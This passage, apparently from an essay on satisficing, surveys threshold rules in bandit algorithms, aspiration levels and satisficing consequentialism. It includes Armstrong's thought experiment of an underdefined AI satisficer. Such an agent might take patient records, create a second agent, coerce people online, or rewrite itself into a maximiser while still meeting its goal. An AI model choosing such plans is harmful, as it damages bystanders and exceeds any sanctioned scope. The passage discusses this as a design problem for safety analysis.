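A jump also affects attitudes to risk. Alaoui and Penta show that someone with such a utility function will take gambles that could land on either side of the target when success is unlikely, and avoid them when it is likely. Suppose a bird needs nine seeds to survive the night and maximises its chance of getting them. If one patch offers eight seeds for certain and another offers either none or twelve with equal probability, the bird should choose the second, though its average is only six. If the safe patch offers ten, the bird should stay there even when the other patch offers an even chance of none or forty. *Satisficing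 as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) cites studies in which real animals tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake is below their requirement, and reliable ones when it is above.

The evidence that people's utility jumps at a threshold is mixed. Alaoui and Penta cite an experiment that supported such a jump, later studies that replicated it, and suggestive results from marathon runners. Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, tested the common assumption that people have an aspiration level at zero, the line between winning and losing money. If utility jumps at zero, a small change that moves an outcome across that line should noticeably alter how attractive a lottery is. Their two experiments, which used lotteries of varying complexity, found no evidence of a jump at zero. People may still have aspiration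 levels elsewhere, but researchers can't assume they have one at zero.

### Satisfaction and sufficiency

All these rules assume that the agent knows the probabilities. If it has to learn them, it can be unsure whether an option meets the threshold. The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent chooses repeatedly among several "arms", each of which gives a random reward with an unknown mean, and learns about an arm only by trying it.

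Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, distinguish two meanings of "good enough". The first, satisfaction, concerns the reward, and an arm is satisfying if its mean reward is at least a threshold M. The second, sufficiency, concerns the agent's confidence, and an arm is sufficing if, given the agent's current beliefs, the probability that it is satisfying is greater than 1 − δ. An agent can set a low M and still require high confidence that an arm meets it, or the reverse.

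Suppose a machine's output is normally distributed from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 paperclips, and the agent starts with no information about the mean. M is nine, and the average so far is ten.

| Runs so far, averaging ten | Probability that the true mean is at least nine |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.95 |
| 49 | 0.99 |

An agent with δ = 0.05 can settle on this machine after 25 runs, and one with δ = 0.01 after 49. An agent with δ = 0 needs certainty, which no finite number of runs can provide. Reverdy and colleagues conclude that such an agent never stops exploring, whereas an agent with any δ above zero can settle on a set of acceptable arms in finite time.

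An agent that settles may still be wrong. With δ = 0.05, the chance that the machine's true mean is below nine may be nearly one in twenty. Reverdy and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the chosen machines' means fall short of M, but they stop counting the shortfall once the agent is confident enough. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, keep counting it. They observe that an agent that explores for a while and then commits permanently always has a small chance of having chosen badly, so its expected shortfall grows in proportion to the time it runs.

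The paper's own method, SELECT, avoids this by never committing permanently to an arm. It picks a promising arm, tries it a set number of times, and then stays with it while checking a lower confidence bound, a value that the arm's true mean very probably exceeds. If the bound drops below the threshold, SELECT looks for another arm. If at least one arm has a mean above the threshold, the total expected shortfall stays below a fixed limit, however long the process runs.

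This is hard to reconcile with Reverdy and colleagues' statement that with δ = 0 the shortfall must keep growing, though only with the logarithm of time. They took that bound from a problem where the agent must find the k best arms by comparing them with one another. An agent that knows the threshold needs less information, because it can test a single arm against it. So an agent that never becomes certain can still do well, provided it keeps checking the arm it is using.

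Reverdy and colleagues also consider agents that need each reward, not just the mean, to be high enough. They call the agent "happy" when a single reward reaches a level M. An arm is satisfying if it makes the agent happy with probability at least Π. This is the confidence rule with Π in place of c, and δ again measures how sure the agent must be that the arm meets the condition. Feng and colleagues give the example of a cloud service operator who wants at least 99 per cent of requests completed within a time limit. The time limit corresponds to M and the 99 per cent to Π. The operator still has to choose δ, which determines how much testing a configuration needs.

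Applying the threshold to the mean reward can give a different answer from applying it to individual rewards. Suppose one machine averages 10 paperclips with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 12 with a standard deviation of 6. Both averages are above the threshold of nine. If rewards are normally distributed, the first machine produces at least nine paperclips in 84 per cent of runs and the second in 69 per cent. If the required probability, Π, is 0.8, only the first machine is satisfying when the threshold applies to individual rewards.

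Reverdy and colleagues suggest that which of the two a designer should use depends on how often the agent chooses before the result matters. An animal that needs a certain amount of food each day and makes many small choices can rely on the mean, because good and bad results largely cancel out by evening. The mean is the wrong quantity if each choice has to succeed by itself. Even with repeated choices, it would be a poor guide to the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble in practice, because the agent would have to take the gamble about 10¹⁰⁰ times before it could expect to win once.

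## Setting the threshold and the baseline it is measured from

All of these rules require somebody to choose the number t. Its meaning is plain if it counts paperclips, but if t is a utility, its meaning depends on which numbers somebody chose to represent the preferences, because different numbers can represent the same preferences.

### The zero and the unit

If a function u represents an agent's preferences between lotteries, so does any function of the form

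v = au + b

where a is positive. Multiplying by a changes the unit, and adding b moves the zero point. Neither step changes which option has the highest expected utility, so neither affects a maximiser. Temperature scales have the same freedom. A reading of 20°C looks like twice 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the two readings are 68° and 50°.

A satisficer can be sensitive to where zero is set on its utility scale. One comment on *Defining a limited satisficer* suggested stopping at 90 per cent of the maximum utility. A looser rule of this kind might accept any option worth at least 70 per cent of the best. If the best option is worth 100 and another is worth 60, the threshold is 70 and the second option fails. Adding 100 to every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but the options are now worth 200 and 160, the threshold is 140, and the second option passes.

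If a rule asks for a fraction p of the best, adding b to every utility lowers the bar by (1 − p)b on the original scale. In the example this is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which takes the bar from 70 to 40. If b is large enough, every option passes. Subtracting a constant can instead make every option fail. Subtracting 110 from the original utilities of 100 and 60 gives −10 and −50. The bar is then 70 per cent of −10, which is −7, so even the best option fails.

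Scores such as prices have a more natural zero, but there may still be a choice about where to set it. An offer of $16,000 is 64 per cent of an offer of $25,000. If the seller owes the bank $10,000 and counts only what she will keep, the offers are worth $6,000 and $15,000 to her, and the lower is 40 per cent of the higher.

Comparisons between differences don't have this problem. An option worth 60 is three fifths of the way from 0 to 100. Adding 100 to every utility makes it worth 160, which is still three fifths of the way from 100 to 200. A percentage of a utility therefore needs two reference points. The best option can be one, and the designer has to find the other.

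### Absolute and comparative thresholds

The philosopher Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, takes the present situation as the other reference point. He distinguishes two meanings of "good enough" that earlier writers had conflated. In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed level of goodness. In comparative satisficing, it is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. Hurka measures this closeness as a share of the largest possible improvement.

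Suppose the fixed level is 50 and the required share is 75 per cent.

| Situation now | Best the agent can achieve | Absolute rule requires | Comparative rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 60 | 100 | no improvement | 90 |

The rules agree in the top row, which is the kind of case most people have in mind when they discuss satisficing. The absolute rule is more demanding than the other when the fixed level is out of reach, and less demanding when the situation is already above that level.

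Hurka judges the rules by cases like those in the lower rows. He finds it unacceptable that the comparative rule lets you relieve only part of someone's intense pain when you could relieve all of it without any sacrifice. The absolute rule does better with pleasure, since it implies that a person who has had a good lunch does nothing wrong by not fetching a free chocolate bar. But Hurka thinks it fails for achievement. A Bach or an Einstein could reach an ordinary level with little effort, and the rule would then excuse them from developing their talents further. If the level were high enough to require more of them, most people would never reach it.

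Hurka relies on intuitions about cases and claims only that, on balance, they favour different rules for different values. A reader who thinks Bach had no duty to write another cantata will not be persuaded. The example still shows why an absolute threshold is hard to set, because the same number can be trivial for one agent and unreachable for another.

Ben Bradley set out several versions of the idea more formally in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). Consequentialism holds that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. Bradley's aim was to refute the satisficing form of it, and Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, wrote a reply. If u(x) is the utility of an act x, and "best" and "worst" are the utilities of the best and worst acts available, Bradley's versions come to this:

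- **ALSC:** x is right if and only if u(x) ≥ n, or x has the highest utility available.
- **CSC1:** x is right if and only if (best − u(x)) / (best − worst) ≤ n, where n is between 0 and 1.
- **CSC2:** x is right if and only if u(x) + n ≥ best, where n is greater than 0.
- **DSC:** x is right if and only if it passes an absolute test or a comparative one.

DSC is the most permissive of these, since passing either test is enough. Hurka reads Michael Slote as suggesting a theory of this kind, which relaxes the maximising requirement in both ways.

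CSC1 divides an option's shortfall from the best by the range between the best and worst options, so the scale's zero and unit don't affect the result. Its weakness is that adding a worse option can make other options pass. Suppose n is 0.3 and the options are worth 100, 60 and 0. The option worth 60 fails because its shortfall is 40 and the range is 100, which gives 0.4. If we add an option worth −100, the range becomes 200 and the ratio falls to 0.2, so the option worth 60 passes. If the added option were worth −234 instead, even the option worth 0 would pass, because 100/334 is just under 0.3.

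The terrible option lowered the standard for everything else, even though nobody was going to choose it. A house seller can always burn her house down, so whether she may accept a mediocre offer would depend on whether that option was listed. An agent that takes the 60 only when the terrible option is available also violates the consistency condition in Rubinstein's theorem, so no ranking of the options fits its choices.

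The worst option has no effect on CSC2. If n is 30 and the best option is worth 100, an option worth 60 fails whatever else is on the list. But the allowed gap stays the same however much is at stake. If the options are worth 25, 10 and 0, even the worst passes. If they are worth 10,000, 9,960 and 0, the middle one fails, although it gives up only 0.4 per cent of the range.

The rules also differ in what someone has to do to keep their verdicts the same when the utilities change scale.

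| Rule | After adding 100 to every utility | After multiplying every utility by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage of the best | no fixed percentage will do | nothing |
| ALSC | add 100 to n | multiply n by 10 |
| CSC2 | nothing | multiply n by 10 |
| CSC1 | nothing | nothing |
| Hurka's share of the possible improvement | nothing | nothing |

Correcting n is easy for someone who knows the scale has changed. But if one person writes the utilities and another sets n, neither may notice that n no longer means what it did.

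### Choosing a baseline

The threshold can be measured from other baselines, and the choice of baseline can change which options count as good enough, even when the options are few and ordinary. Suppose a patient's health is at 50 and the illness is slowly getting worse. Operating would bring the patient's health to 90, prescribing a drug to 60, prescribing exercises to 45, doing nothing to 40, and giving the wrong drug to 0.

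| Baseline | Rule | Satisfactory options |
|---|---|---|
| State before acting | at least 50 | operation, drug |
| Doing nothing | at least 40 | all but the wrong drug |
| Best option | within 20 of 90 | operation |
| Worst option | at least 45 above 0 | operation, drug, exercises |
| Percentile | at least as good as 80 per cent of the options | operation, drug |

The state before acting is the easiest baseline to observe, but using it credits or blames the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Measured from that baseline, the exercises fail even though they help. If the patient were going to recover to 70 without treatment, a drug that limited the recovery to 55 would still pass.

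Rogers faced this problem when answering Bradley's charge that satisficing theories let people prevent good outcomes for no reason. One version Rogers tries forbids any act that makes the situation worse than it was before. In Rogers's counterexample, Smith eats a cookie and enjoys it. Nothing is worse than it was, but if Smith had left the cookie alone, he would have had the same pleasure and other people would have had some too. The theory Rogers finally defends takes into account both the situation before the act and the results of the other available acts.

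Measuring from the result of doing nothing handles the case of the recovering patient, because it compares 55 with 70. But it requires a forecast of that result and a decision about what counts as doing nothing. That decision is difficult when stopping has effects of its own, as when a doctor who stops in the middle of an operation can harm the patient.

*Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (Vallentyne 2006) mentions two ways to fix a satisfactory level, the percentile rule and 80 per cent of the maximum value, and does not choose between them. Vallentyne's main complaints against maximising are that it demands too much sacrifice and leaves people too few permissible choices. A percentile rule addresses the second complaint, because roughly the top fifth of the options will always pass. But when nearly all the options are bad, the rule still permits some of the bad ones.

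It also depends on how someone counts the options. Suppose the doctor's list includes the wrong drug at six different doses, all worth 0. The exercises now pass because they are at least as good as eight of the ten options, even though the patient's prospects have not changed. One way around this is to take the percentile of a probability distribution over actions instead of a list, as some AI system designs do.

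Vallentyne also describes building the baseline into the value itself, so that an outcome is good if it is much better than the status quo, bad if it is much worse, and neutral otherwise. With only three values, many options will usually tie for best, so even a maximiser has plenty of choice. This resembles Simon's two-valued scale of satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. But defining "much" requires setting another threshold.

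### Thresholds out of reach, already met or undefined

If no option reaches n, the second half of ALSC requires the agent to maximise. For example, if the options are worth 49, 30 and 10, an agent with n at 30 may take either of the first two, but with n at 50 it must take the 49. A designer who wanted an undemanding agent but overestimated the best available option by one point would therefore get a maximiser. Without the second half of ALSC, there would be no right act when no option reaches n, and the designer would again need to specify what the agent does in that case.

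At the other extreme, the threshold may already be met, in which case Hurka's absolute rule requires no improvement. ALSC is weaker still, because it depends only on the utility of the result. If the situation is worth 60 and the threshold n is 50, the agent may do nothing or even reduce the situation's value to 50. This is why Rogers took the state before the act into account.

Comparative rules fail when there is no best option. Suppose you may name any whole number and will receive that many happy days. Whatever number you name, a larger one would have been better. Philosophers call this an "ever better" situation, and Tucker discusses it as a case where satisficing may have an advantage. Maximising permits no number, and neither do CSC1 and CSC2, since both measure from the best option. ALSC permits any number of days worth at least n.

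Some cases with no best option are easy to fix. If the options are worth 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, their utilities approach 1 without reaching it, so CSC2 could measure the gap from 1. With a permitted gap of 0.01, every option from k = 100 onwards would pass. This doesn't work for the happy days if each day adds the same amount of utility, because utility then grows without limit.

An absolute rule can have the same problem. If the options are worth 40 − 1/k and n is 50, no option satisfies the first half of ALSC, because none reaches 50, or the second half, because none is the best. ALSC therefore permits nothing. An absolute threshold avoids the problem only when at least one option reaches it.

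### Thresholds that move

Simon thought that the rise and fall of the aspiration level would tend to ensure that at least one option was satisfactory, but not too many. The right threshold then doesn't have to be guessed in advance, but a threshold that keeps adjusting may end up very close to the value of the best option.

*Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) proves a result of this kind for an agent that faces the same choice repeatedly and doesn't know how much utility each option will yield. For each option, the agent adds up u(r) − H over all the occasions on which it chose that option, where u(r) is the utility of the result and H is the aspiration level. An untried option has a total of zero. The agent therefore sticks with what has worked while some option has a positive total, and tries a new one when every option it has tried has a negative total.

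The aspiration level, H, follows two principles. It is "realistic" if it moves towards the best average performance so far, and "ambitious" if it either starts high or occasionally jumps above that average. The jumps must never stop, but they become rarer over time. For example, an agent that starts with H = 3 might face two machines, one that always pays 5 and one that always pays 8. If it tries the first machine, it stays there because 5 exceeds H, and H rises towards 5. Without ambition, the agent will never try the second machine. But if H jumps to 6, the first machine's total payoff relative to H becomes negative, so the agent tries the second machine, receives 8, and stays there while H rises towards 8.

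Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that an agent whose level keeps jumping will, with probability 1, choose the options with the highest expected utility in all but a vanishing fraction of periods, whatever level it starts from. A high starting level without later jumps can also work, but how high it has to be depends on payoffs the agent doesn't know. An agent that is ambitious but not realistic finds all options almost equally unsatisfactory and chooses nearly at random.

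This result is useful to someone who satisfices only because information is scarce, since the agent ends up making the best choice without ever having to calculate it. But if the agent was meant to stop short of the best choice, the theorem is a reason to be cautious about letting the threshold adjust.

A threshold can also depend on what other people achieve. In *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025) modelled a firm in which many managers each use one of a very large number of alternatives, such as product designs. Each alternative has a payoff between 0 and 1. A manager whose payoff reaches the aspiration level keeps their alternative, and any other manager picks a new one at random. In every period, each payoff has a probability q of being redrawn. Denrell and colleagues asked which shared aspiration level gives the highest average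 payoff in the long run.

If the level is a fixed payoff, the best level is 1/(1 + √q). If it is a multiple of the average payoff, the best multiple is 1. If it is a rank, the best rule is to beat a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + √q) of one's colleagues.

| q | Best fixed payoff | Best multiple of the average | Best share of colleagues to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.04 | 0.83 | 1 | 17% |
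| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1 | 33% |

As conditions become less stable, the best threshold falls, stays the same or rises, depending only on the baseline it is measured from. The rules in each row still set the same cutoff. When q is 0.04, the average payoff under the best rule is 0.83, and 17 per cent of managers earn less than that. In stable conditions, most managers have already found something good and can keep it, so few fall below the cutoff.

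Some rules require more knowledge to set than others. A firm that kept the fixed level of 0.83 after q rose from 0.04 to 0.25 would average 0.64 instead of the 0.67 it could have had. A rule telling everyone to do at least as well as the average would not need to change. A solitary agent can't use that rule, however, because it requires comparable colleagues who are also searching.

All these rules assume a single measure of success. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, described a process for people with several goals and no way to trade one off against another. A company that cares about profit and market share, for example, sets a level for each and ranks the goals by urgency. If both levels are feasible together, it raises the level of the more urgent goal by one step. If that is infeasible, it tries raising the other. If the starting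 levels are infeasible, it lowers them until it finds a combination it can achieve. It stops when the levels are feasible and it can't raise either.

Suppose that any combination of levels totalling 6 or less is feasible, and the company starts with 2 for profit and 2 for market share. If profit is more urgent, the company moves to 3 and 2, then to 4 and 2, and stops. If market share is more urgent, it ends with 2 and 4. It never judges which result is better overall, so it has no utility function to maximise. But it still raises its goals until neither can rise without the other falling, which leaves nothing in reserve.

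Selten reported two experiments that tested this theory. Participants ran a monopoly for fifty periods in one, and a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises in the other. They could choose their own goals, and in more than 90 per cent of periods they chose several. The theory predicts that people raise exactly one goal when they can improve, lower exactly one when their goals are infeasible, and otherwise carry out the plan. Selten scored these predictions by taking the share that came true and subtracting the share of all possible changes that the theory allowed. By this measure, he found them highly successful compared with those in other experiments. One participant who always kept track of profit, quality and brand awareness earned over 94 per cent of the maximum possible profit.

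Armstrong wanted a moving threshold for a different purpose. People usually judge how hard a problem is before setting a threshold, and *Defining a limited satisficer* proposes to automate that step by making the threshold t depend on facts such as how easily the agent can increase u. Such an agent might lower its threshold when someone obstructs it, instead of using all its resources to meet the old one. The post gives no formula for t, and one that raises t whenever u is easy to increase would give the most capable agents the highest thresholds. The measure of ease would also have to count harm to others, since burning down the neighbours' houses may be an easy way to increase u.

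In a reply, one commenter suggested other stopping points, such as continuing while the search takes few resources, or stopping when the rate of improvement falls too low. They noted that each of these was an ordinary optimisation procedure with a different stopping condition, and might have some of an optimiser's drawbacks.

### A threshold just below the best

Shinriki and colleagues tested a satisficer whose "optimal" threshold lies halfway between the average rewards of the best arm and the second-best. If the best arm pays out 80 per cent of the time and the next 70 per cent, the threshold is 75 per cent. Only the best arm meets that threshold, so satisficing is equivalent to optimising.

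The rule comes from an earlier paper by the same group. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives each arm the value n(E − R), where n is the number of times the agent has tried it, E is its average reward so far and R is the threshold. The agent picks the arm with the highest value. This leads it to explore when no arm's average reaches the threshold, and to favour arms it has tried often when one does. In the paper's example, one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another 0.6 over two. If R is 0.7, the values are −2.1 and −0.2, and the agent picks the second arm, partly because it has tried it so little. If R is 0.3, the values are 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent picks the first arm because it has tried it more, despite its lower average.

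Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that the agent eventually settles on satisfactory arms if any exist. They also argued that with the midpoint as the threshold, its total loss compared with always playing the best arm stays below a fixed limit. Without such information about the rewards, that loss must grow at least logarithmically with the number of trials. Their argument for the limit uses an approximation they admit is not strict, though their simulations agreed with it.

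Shinriki and colleagues gave the agent eight arms, each with a payout probability drawn at random between 0 and 1, and ran 1,000 simulations. They set the threshold either at the midpoint or at 1.0, which no arm could be expected to reach. They compared their rule with SAT-UCB⁺, another satisficing method, and with a version of their own rule that chooses partly at random. They also tested a version that lowers its threshold as evidence comes in.

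With the threshold at the midpoint, the fixed rule and its random version both lost less than SAT-UCB⁺. With the threshold at 1.0, every arm was unsatisfactory, so both kept exploring and their losses grew in proportion to time. The version with the adjustable threshold lost less than SAT-UCB⁺ in both cases.

The adjustment depends on how strong the evidence is against each rival of the leading arm. Suppose the leader has averaged 0.8 and its only rival 0.6. After ten trials of the rival, the threshold is about 0.91, so the agent still has good reason to explore. After fifty trials with the same average, the threshold is just above 0.80, and the agent mostly stays with the leader. The threshold never rises above its starting level. Shinriki and colleagues have no proof that this version is optimal, and they tested it only on arms with fixed probabilities.

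The midpoint is ideal only by a maximiser's standard. Shinriki and colleagues counted every choice of an arm other than the best as a loss, even if the arm was satisfactory, so that they could compare satisficing methods with an optimising one. The midpoint also requires knowledge that a satisficer would not normally have. Someone who knows it knows almost exactly how good the best arm is, even without knowing which arm that is. With eight arms drawn in this way, the top two pay out with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.78 on average, so a guessed threshold would have to fall within a narrow range to separate them.

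People may not respond to an ambitious threshold as this agent does. In the laboratory experiments of *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, subjects with a high aspiration level in a bandit problem explored less than others, and more narrowly when they did explore.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also mention setting the threshold by what the agent needs. An animal that has to find food about once every two days could set it at 0.5 without knowing anything about the best feeding ground. If there are eight grounds with probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, about four will be good enough on average. Which one the animal settles on may depend mostly on where it looked first.

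## Which satisfactory option is chosen

Even a well-chosen threshold usually leaves several options above it, and a definition that only sets a threshold does not determine which one the agent takes. Armstrong calls the satisficer "underdefined" in *Defining a limited satisficer*, and had already illustrated the problem in 2015 with an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5. In one minute, it can press a button that creates a single paperclip. Its utility starts out as the square of the number of paperclips, so pressing the button gives it a utility of 1, which is more than enough.

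The agent still has a minute left. It could wait, or rewrite itself as a program that only presses buttons. It could send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. It could write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction, force people on Reddit to think of creative ways to press a button, and use the best one. It could turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything, as long as that maximiser would still press the button. All these plans meet the threshold because they end with the button pressed. Even a plan with only a 50% chance of producing a paperclip would meet it, because its expected utility is ½ × 1 = 0.5.

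One reader asked why the agent would do any of these other things unless it gained some utility from them. A maximiser would need such a gain, but a satisficer can accept any plan that reaches 0.5. That doesn't make the cream cheese likely. The agent's choice depends on how the program searches for plans, so someone who knew the utility function and the threshold exactly still couldn't predict it.

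### Five selection rules

A selection rule determines which satisfactory option the agent takes. Suppose a machine has to obtain nine paperclips and has four plans. Let n be the score for each plan's harmful side effects.

| Plan | Paperclips | Minutes of effort | Side effects, n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend them from a spool of wire | 9 | 40 | 0 |
| Order a box from a shop | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Pull them off the patient records next door | 12 | 2 | 50 |
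| Take over a paperclip factory | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

All four plans pass, and the choice depends on the rule:

- **First found:** whichever plan comes up first.
- **Uniformly random:** each plan with probability one quarter.
- **Least effort:** the patient records.
- **Least side effects:** the wire.
- **Highest utility:** the factory, if more paperclips mean more utility.

Taking the first plan found requires the least computation, but the result depends on the order of search, as it did for Vaniver's overly bright room. Vaniver mentioned that the order could be partly random, in which case an observer can predict only how likely each plan is to be chosen. The order could also depend on how earlier plans scored, as in many practical search programs, which try variations on whatever has done best so far. The utility function then affects the order of search as well as when it stops,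 and the program may reach the factory before it considers the wire.

A uniform random choice avoids favouring whichever option the program finds first but, like the percentile rule, it depends on how the options are counted. Suppose Armstrong's agent can perform any of 1,000 actions, including staying still, in each of the 59 seconds before it presses the button. That makes 1,000⁵⁹, or 10¹⁷⁷, possible sequences. If none of them interferes with the button, all are satisfactory, and the agent stays still throughout in only one. If the designer had listed two options, "wait" and "do something else first", the agent would wait half the time. Some AI proposals avoid a uniform choice by sampling from a distribution of actions that people already consider acceptable.

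Choosing the option that takes the least effort is closest to the everyday picture of a satisficer. This rule selects the patient records because the harmless plans take longer. Armstrong suggested a check that would expose this weakness, which is to give the agent hypothetical destructive powers that take no effort to use and see whether it would use them. An agent that minimises effort will use them whenever destruction saves it any effort. The rule also needs a definition of effort. If only the machine's own work counts, forcing strangers on Reddit to do the thinking may count as saving effort.

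Minimising side effects means choosing the plan x with the smallest side effects, n(x), among those whose utility, u(x), is at least the threshold u₀. Besides n being hard to define, this rule puts meeting the threshold ahead of avoiding any amount of harm. Suppose u₀ is 0.5 and there are only two plans, one with a utility of 0.50 and an n of 1,000,000, and the other with a utility of 0.49 and an n of 1. The rule selects the first plan, which does a million times the harm for 0.01 more utility.

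A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* instead described a satisficer as an agent whose utility function penalises disruption and effort. If only side effects are penalised, the agent maximises u(x) − λn(x), where λ is the penalty per unit of harm. With λ at 0.001, the two plans score −999.5 and 0.489, so the agent chooses the second. This result is more sensible, but the agent is now a maximiser, and its behaviour depends on λ as well as n.

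If extra utility usually takes more effort or does more harm, an agent that minimises effort or harm will tend to choose a plan that barely meets the threshold. The plan will then fail if the agent has even slightly overestimated its utility. Armstrong's agent, for example, might save effort by pressing the button so carelessly that the press worked only half the time.

Choosing the satisfactory option with the highest utility avoids this problem, but the threshold then has no effect whenever any option passes it. Armstrong gave his agent a deliberately odd utility function, with an exponential bonus beginning at 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips and a tiny reward for human frowns after 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. These terms don't affect an agent that makes one paperclip and stops, but they could determine what the agent did if it had to choose the satisfactory plan with the highest utility.

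Even maximising can leave a lot undecided. Another commenter compared the problem to maximising the size of the shadow that a ten-dimensional shape casts on a two-dimensional plane. The shape can vary a great deal in the other dimensions without changing its shadow. The commenter thought that accepting a shadow close to the largest would make this worse by allowing even more variation.

### Replacing a good outcome with a worse one

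Satisficing moral theories have a version of the same problem. They list permissible acts and leave the choice among them to the agent. Critics can therefore discredit such a theory by finding one plainly terrible act on the list, even if few people would choose it.

Bradley gave a simple example of such an act. Suppose the threshold is 20. If you stay in your chair, the outcome will be worth 100. If you get up and interfere, it will be worth only 20. Under the absolute rule that Bradley called ALSC, both acts are right because both outcomes reach the threshold, so you do nothing wrong by getting up and making the outcome 80 units worse.

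Bradley called this the gratuitous prevention of goodness, and he argued that other satisficing theories permit it too. Rogers explains that an act is gratuitous in this sense if the agent has no reason for it. Rogers also distinguishes preventing a better outcome from precluding it. Someone who watches the less enjoyable of two films precludes some enjoyment, but the better outcome was not already going to happen. In Bradley's case, the better outcome would have happened if the agent had not acted to stop it.

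A least-effort rule would keep you in the chair, but only because of how the example is set up. If you had to hold a rope to get the outcome worth 100, and letting go would produce the one worth 20, following the same rule would mean letting go.

Tucker argues that a satisficer does have a reason to choose the lesser option. Suppose you can have a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being or a life with 9,000,001. The 9,000,000 units are a strong reason to choose the first life, and therefore to reject the second. Tucker compares this to choosing whether to give 50 units of well-being to Joe or to Jack. The same reason, a gain of 50 units, supports either choice.

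If an outcome worth 20 is good enough, this argument gives the agent a reason to get up from the chair. But the same 20 units are also a reason to stay seated, because the outcome worth 100 includes them. Tucker accepts that a single reason can support several options and leave the agent free to choose among them. This may answer the objection that the agent has no reason for the lesser choice, but it doesn't provide a selection rule, so the agent may still replace the better outcome with the worse one.

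### Mary's choice

In 2001, the philosopher Tim Mulgan argued that satisficing theories also permit murder. Turri's reply, *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, restates Mulgan's example, in which a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. Mary is on a bridge above the track with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and an innocent bystander called Bob. She has four options, none of which would require any sacrifice from her.

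| Mary's option | Passengers who die | Does Bob die? | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | 0 | no | 0 |
| Throw the light sandbag | 2 | no | 2 |
| Throw Bob | 1 | yes | 2 |
| Shoot Bob, whose body stops the trolley | 0 | yes | 1 |

Mulgan assumes that a satisficer would consider throwing the light sandbag good enough, since it saves eight of the ten passengers. But if an outcome with two deaths is good enough, so is any outcome at least as good. Shooting Bob leads to only one death, so satisficing also permits Mary to shoot him.

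The last step works for any rule of the form u(x) ≥ t when u depends only on the number of deaths, because such a rule cannot accept one option and reject another with a higher u. Slater explains in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that a different threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If only the best outcome passes, the theory is as demanding as maximising. If an outcome needs to be only 90 per cent as good as the best, shooting Bob passes, because ten of the eleven people survive.

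This is a bigger problem for a satisficer than for a maximiser. A maximising consequentialist who defends a murder can at least say that it had the best consequences. Slater points out that a satisficer can't say this in Bob's case, because throwing the heavy sandbag would have saved everyone.

### What the agent would have to sacrifice

Turri replies that throwing the light sandbag was never good enough. He proposes that an outcome is not good enough if the agent could have achieved a better one without giving up anything of "appreciable personal importance". Mary gives up nothing by throwing the heavy sandbag, so no other outcome is good enough. Turri thinks this still protects people from excessive demands, because requiring the best outcome is hardly demanding when the agent gives up nothing to achieve it.

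Turri then considers a version in which Mary has a weak spine and throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyse her. He replies that his condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it doesn't imply that Mary may do anything else. He also doubts that morality clearly requires her to accept paralysis. But the best she can now do without a sacrifice is shoot Bob, which leads to one death. The condition therefore rules out throwing the light sandbag, which leads to two deaths, but not shooting Bob. Turri admits that a sufficient condition would also be good to have.

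As a selection rule, the condition requires the agent to do at least as well as the best option that involves no important sacrifice. A machine with nothing of personal importance to lose would always have to choose the best option, which makes this kind of satisficing the same as maximising.

Bradley had considered a related theory, which lets people choose a good-enough outcome over a better one if the better one would make them worse off. This forbids getting up from the chair for no reason, but any personal loss, however small, is enough to justify the good-enough outcome. Someone could pass up a great good to avoid a scratched finger. Rogers calls this an inappropriate prevention of goodness, because the agent has a reason but not a sufficient one.

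Under Rogers's own theory, people may forgo the better outcome only when the sacrifice required is significant compared with what is at stake, or when the better outcome is not "appreciably" better. What counts as appreciable depends partly on the work involved. Trent may keep relaxing on a bench even though walking to a snack stand for a candy bar would give him slightly more pleasure. But Mary may not shoot Bob, even if throwing the heavy sandbag instead would require a very small sacrifice.

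Mulgan objected to Turri that a theory that defines obligations by their cost to the agent is no longer consequentialist. Rogers replies that the fact that the agent bore a cost is one of the consequences. A designer doesn't need to settle that question, but would have to put numbers on "significant" and "appreciably". Rogers leaves the comparison largely to intuition and says he has no precise algorithm for it.

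### A ceiling on willpower

In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell regards Rogers's additions as "epicycles" and prefers to change the structure of the theory. On this view, people should do as much good as they can without having to exert more than a certain amount of willpower. They may choose to exert more, but must then do as much good as they can with that larger amount.

Let u(x) be the total welfare an act produces, e(x) the willpower it takes and X the ceiling. Chappell's rule is then:

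x is permissible if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every option y with e(y) ≤ max(X, e(x)).

If X is 10, for example:

| Act | Willpower | Total welfare | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | no, B does more good and is below the ceiling |
| B | 8 | 50 | yes |
| C | 20 | 45 | no, B does more good with less willpower |
| D | 20 | 80 | yes |

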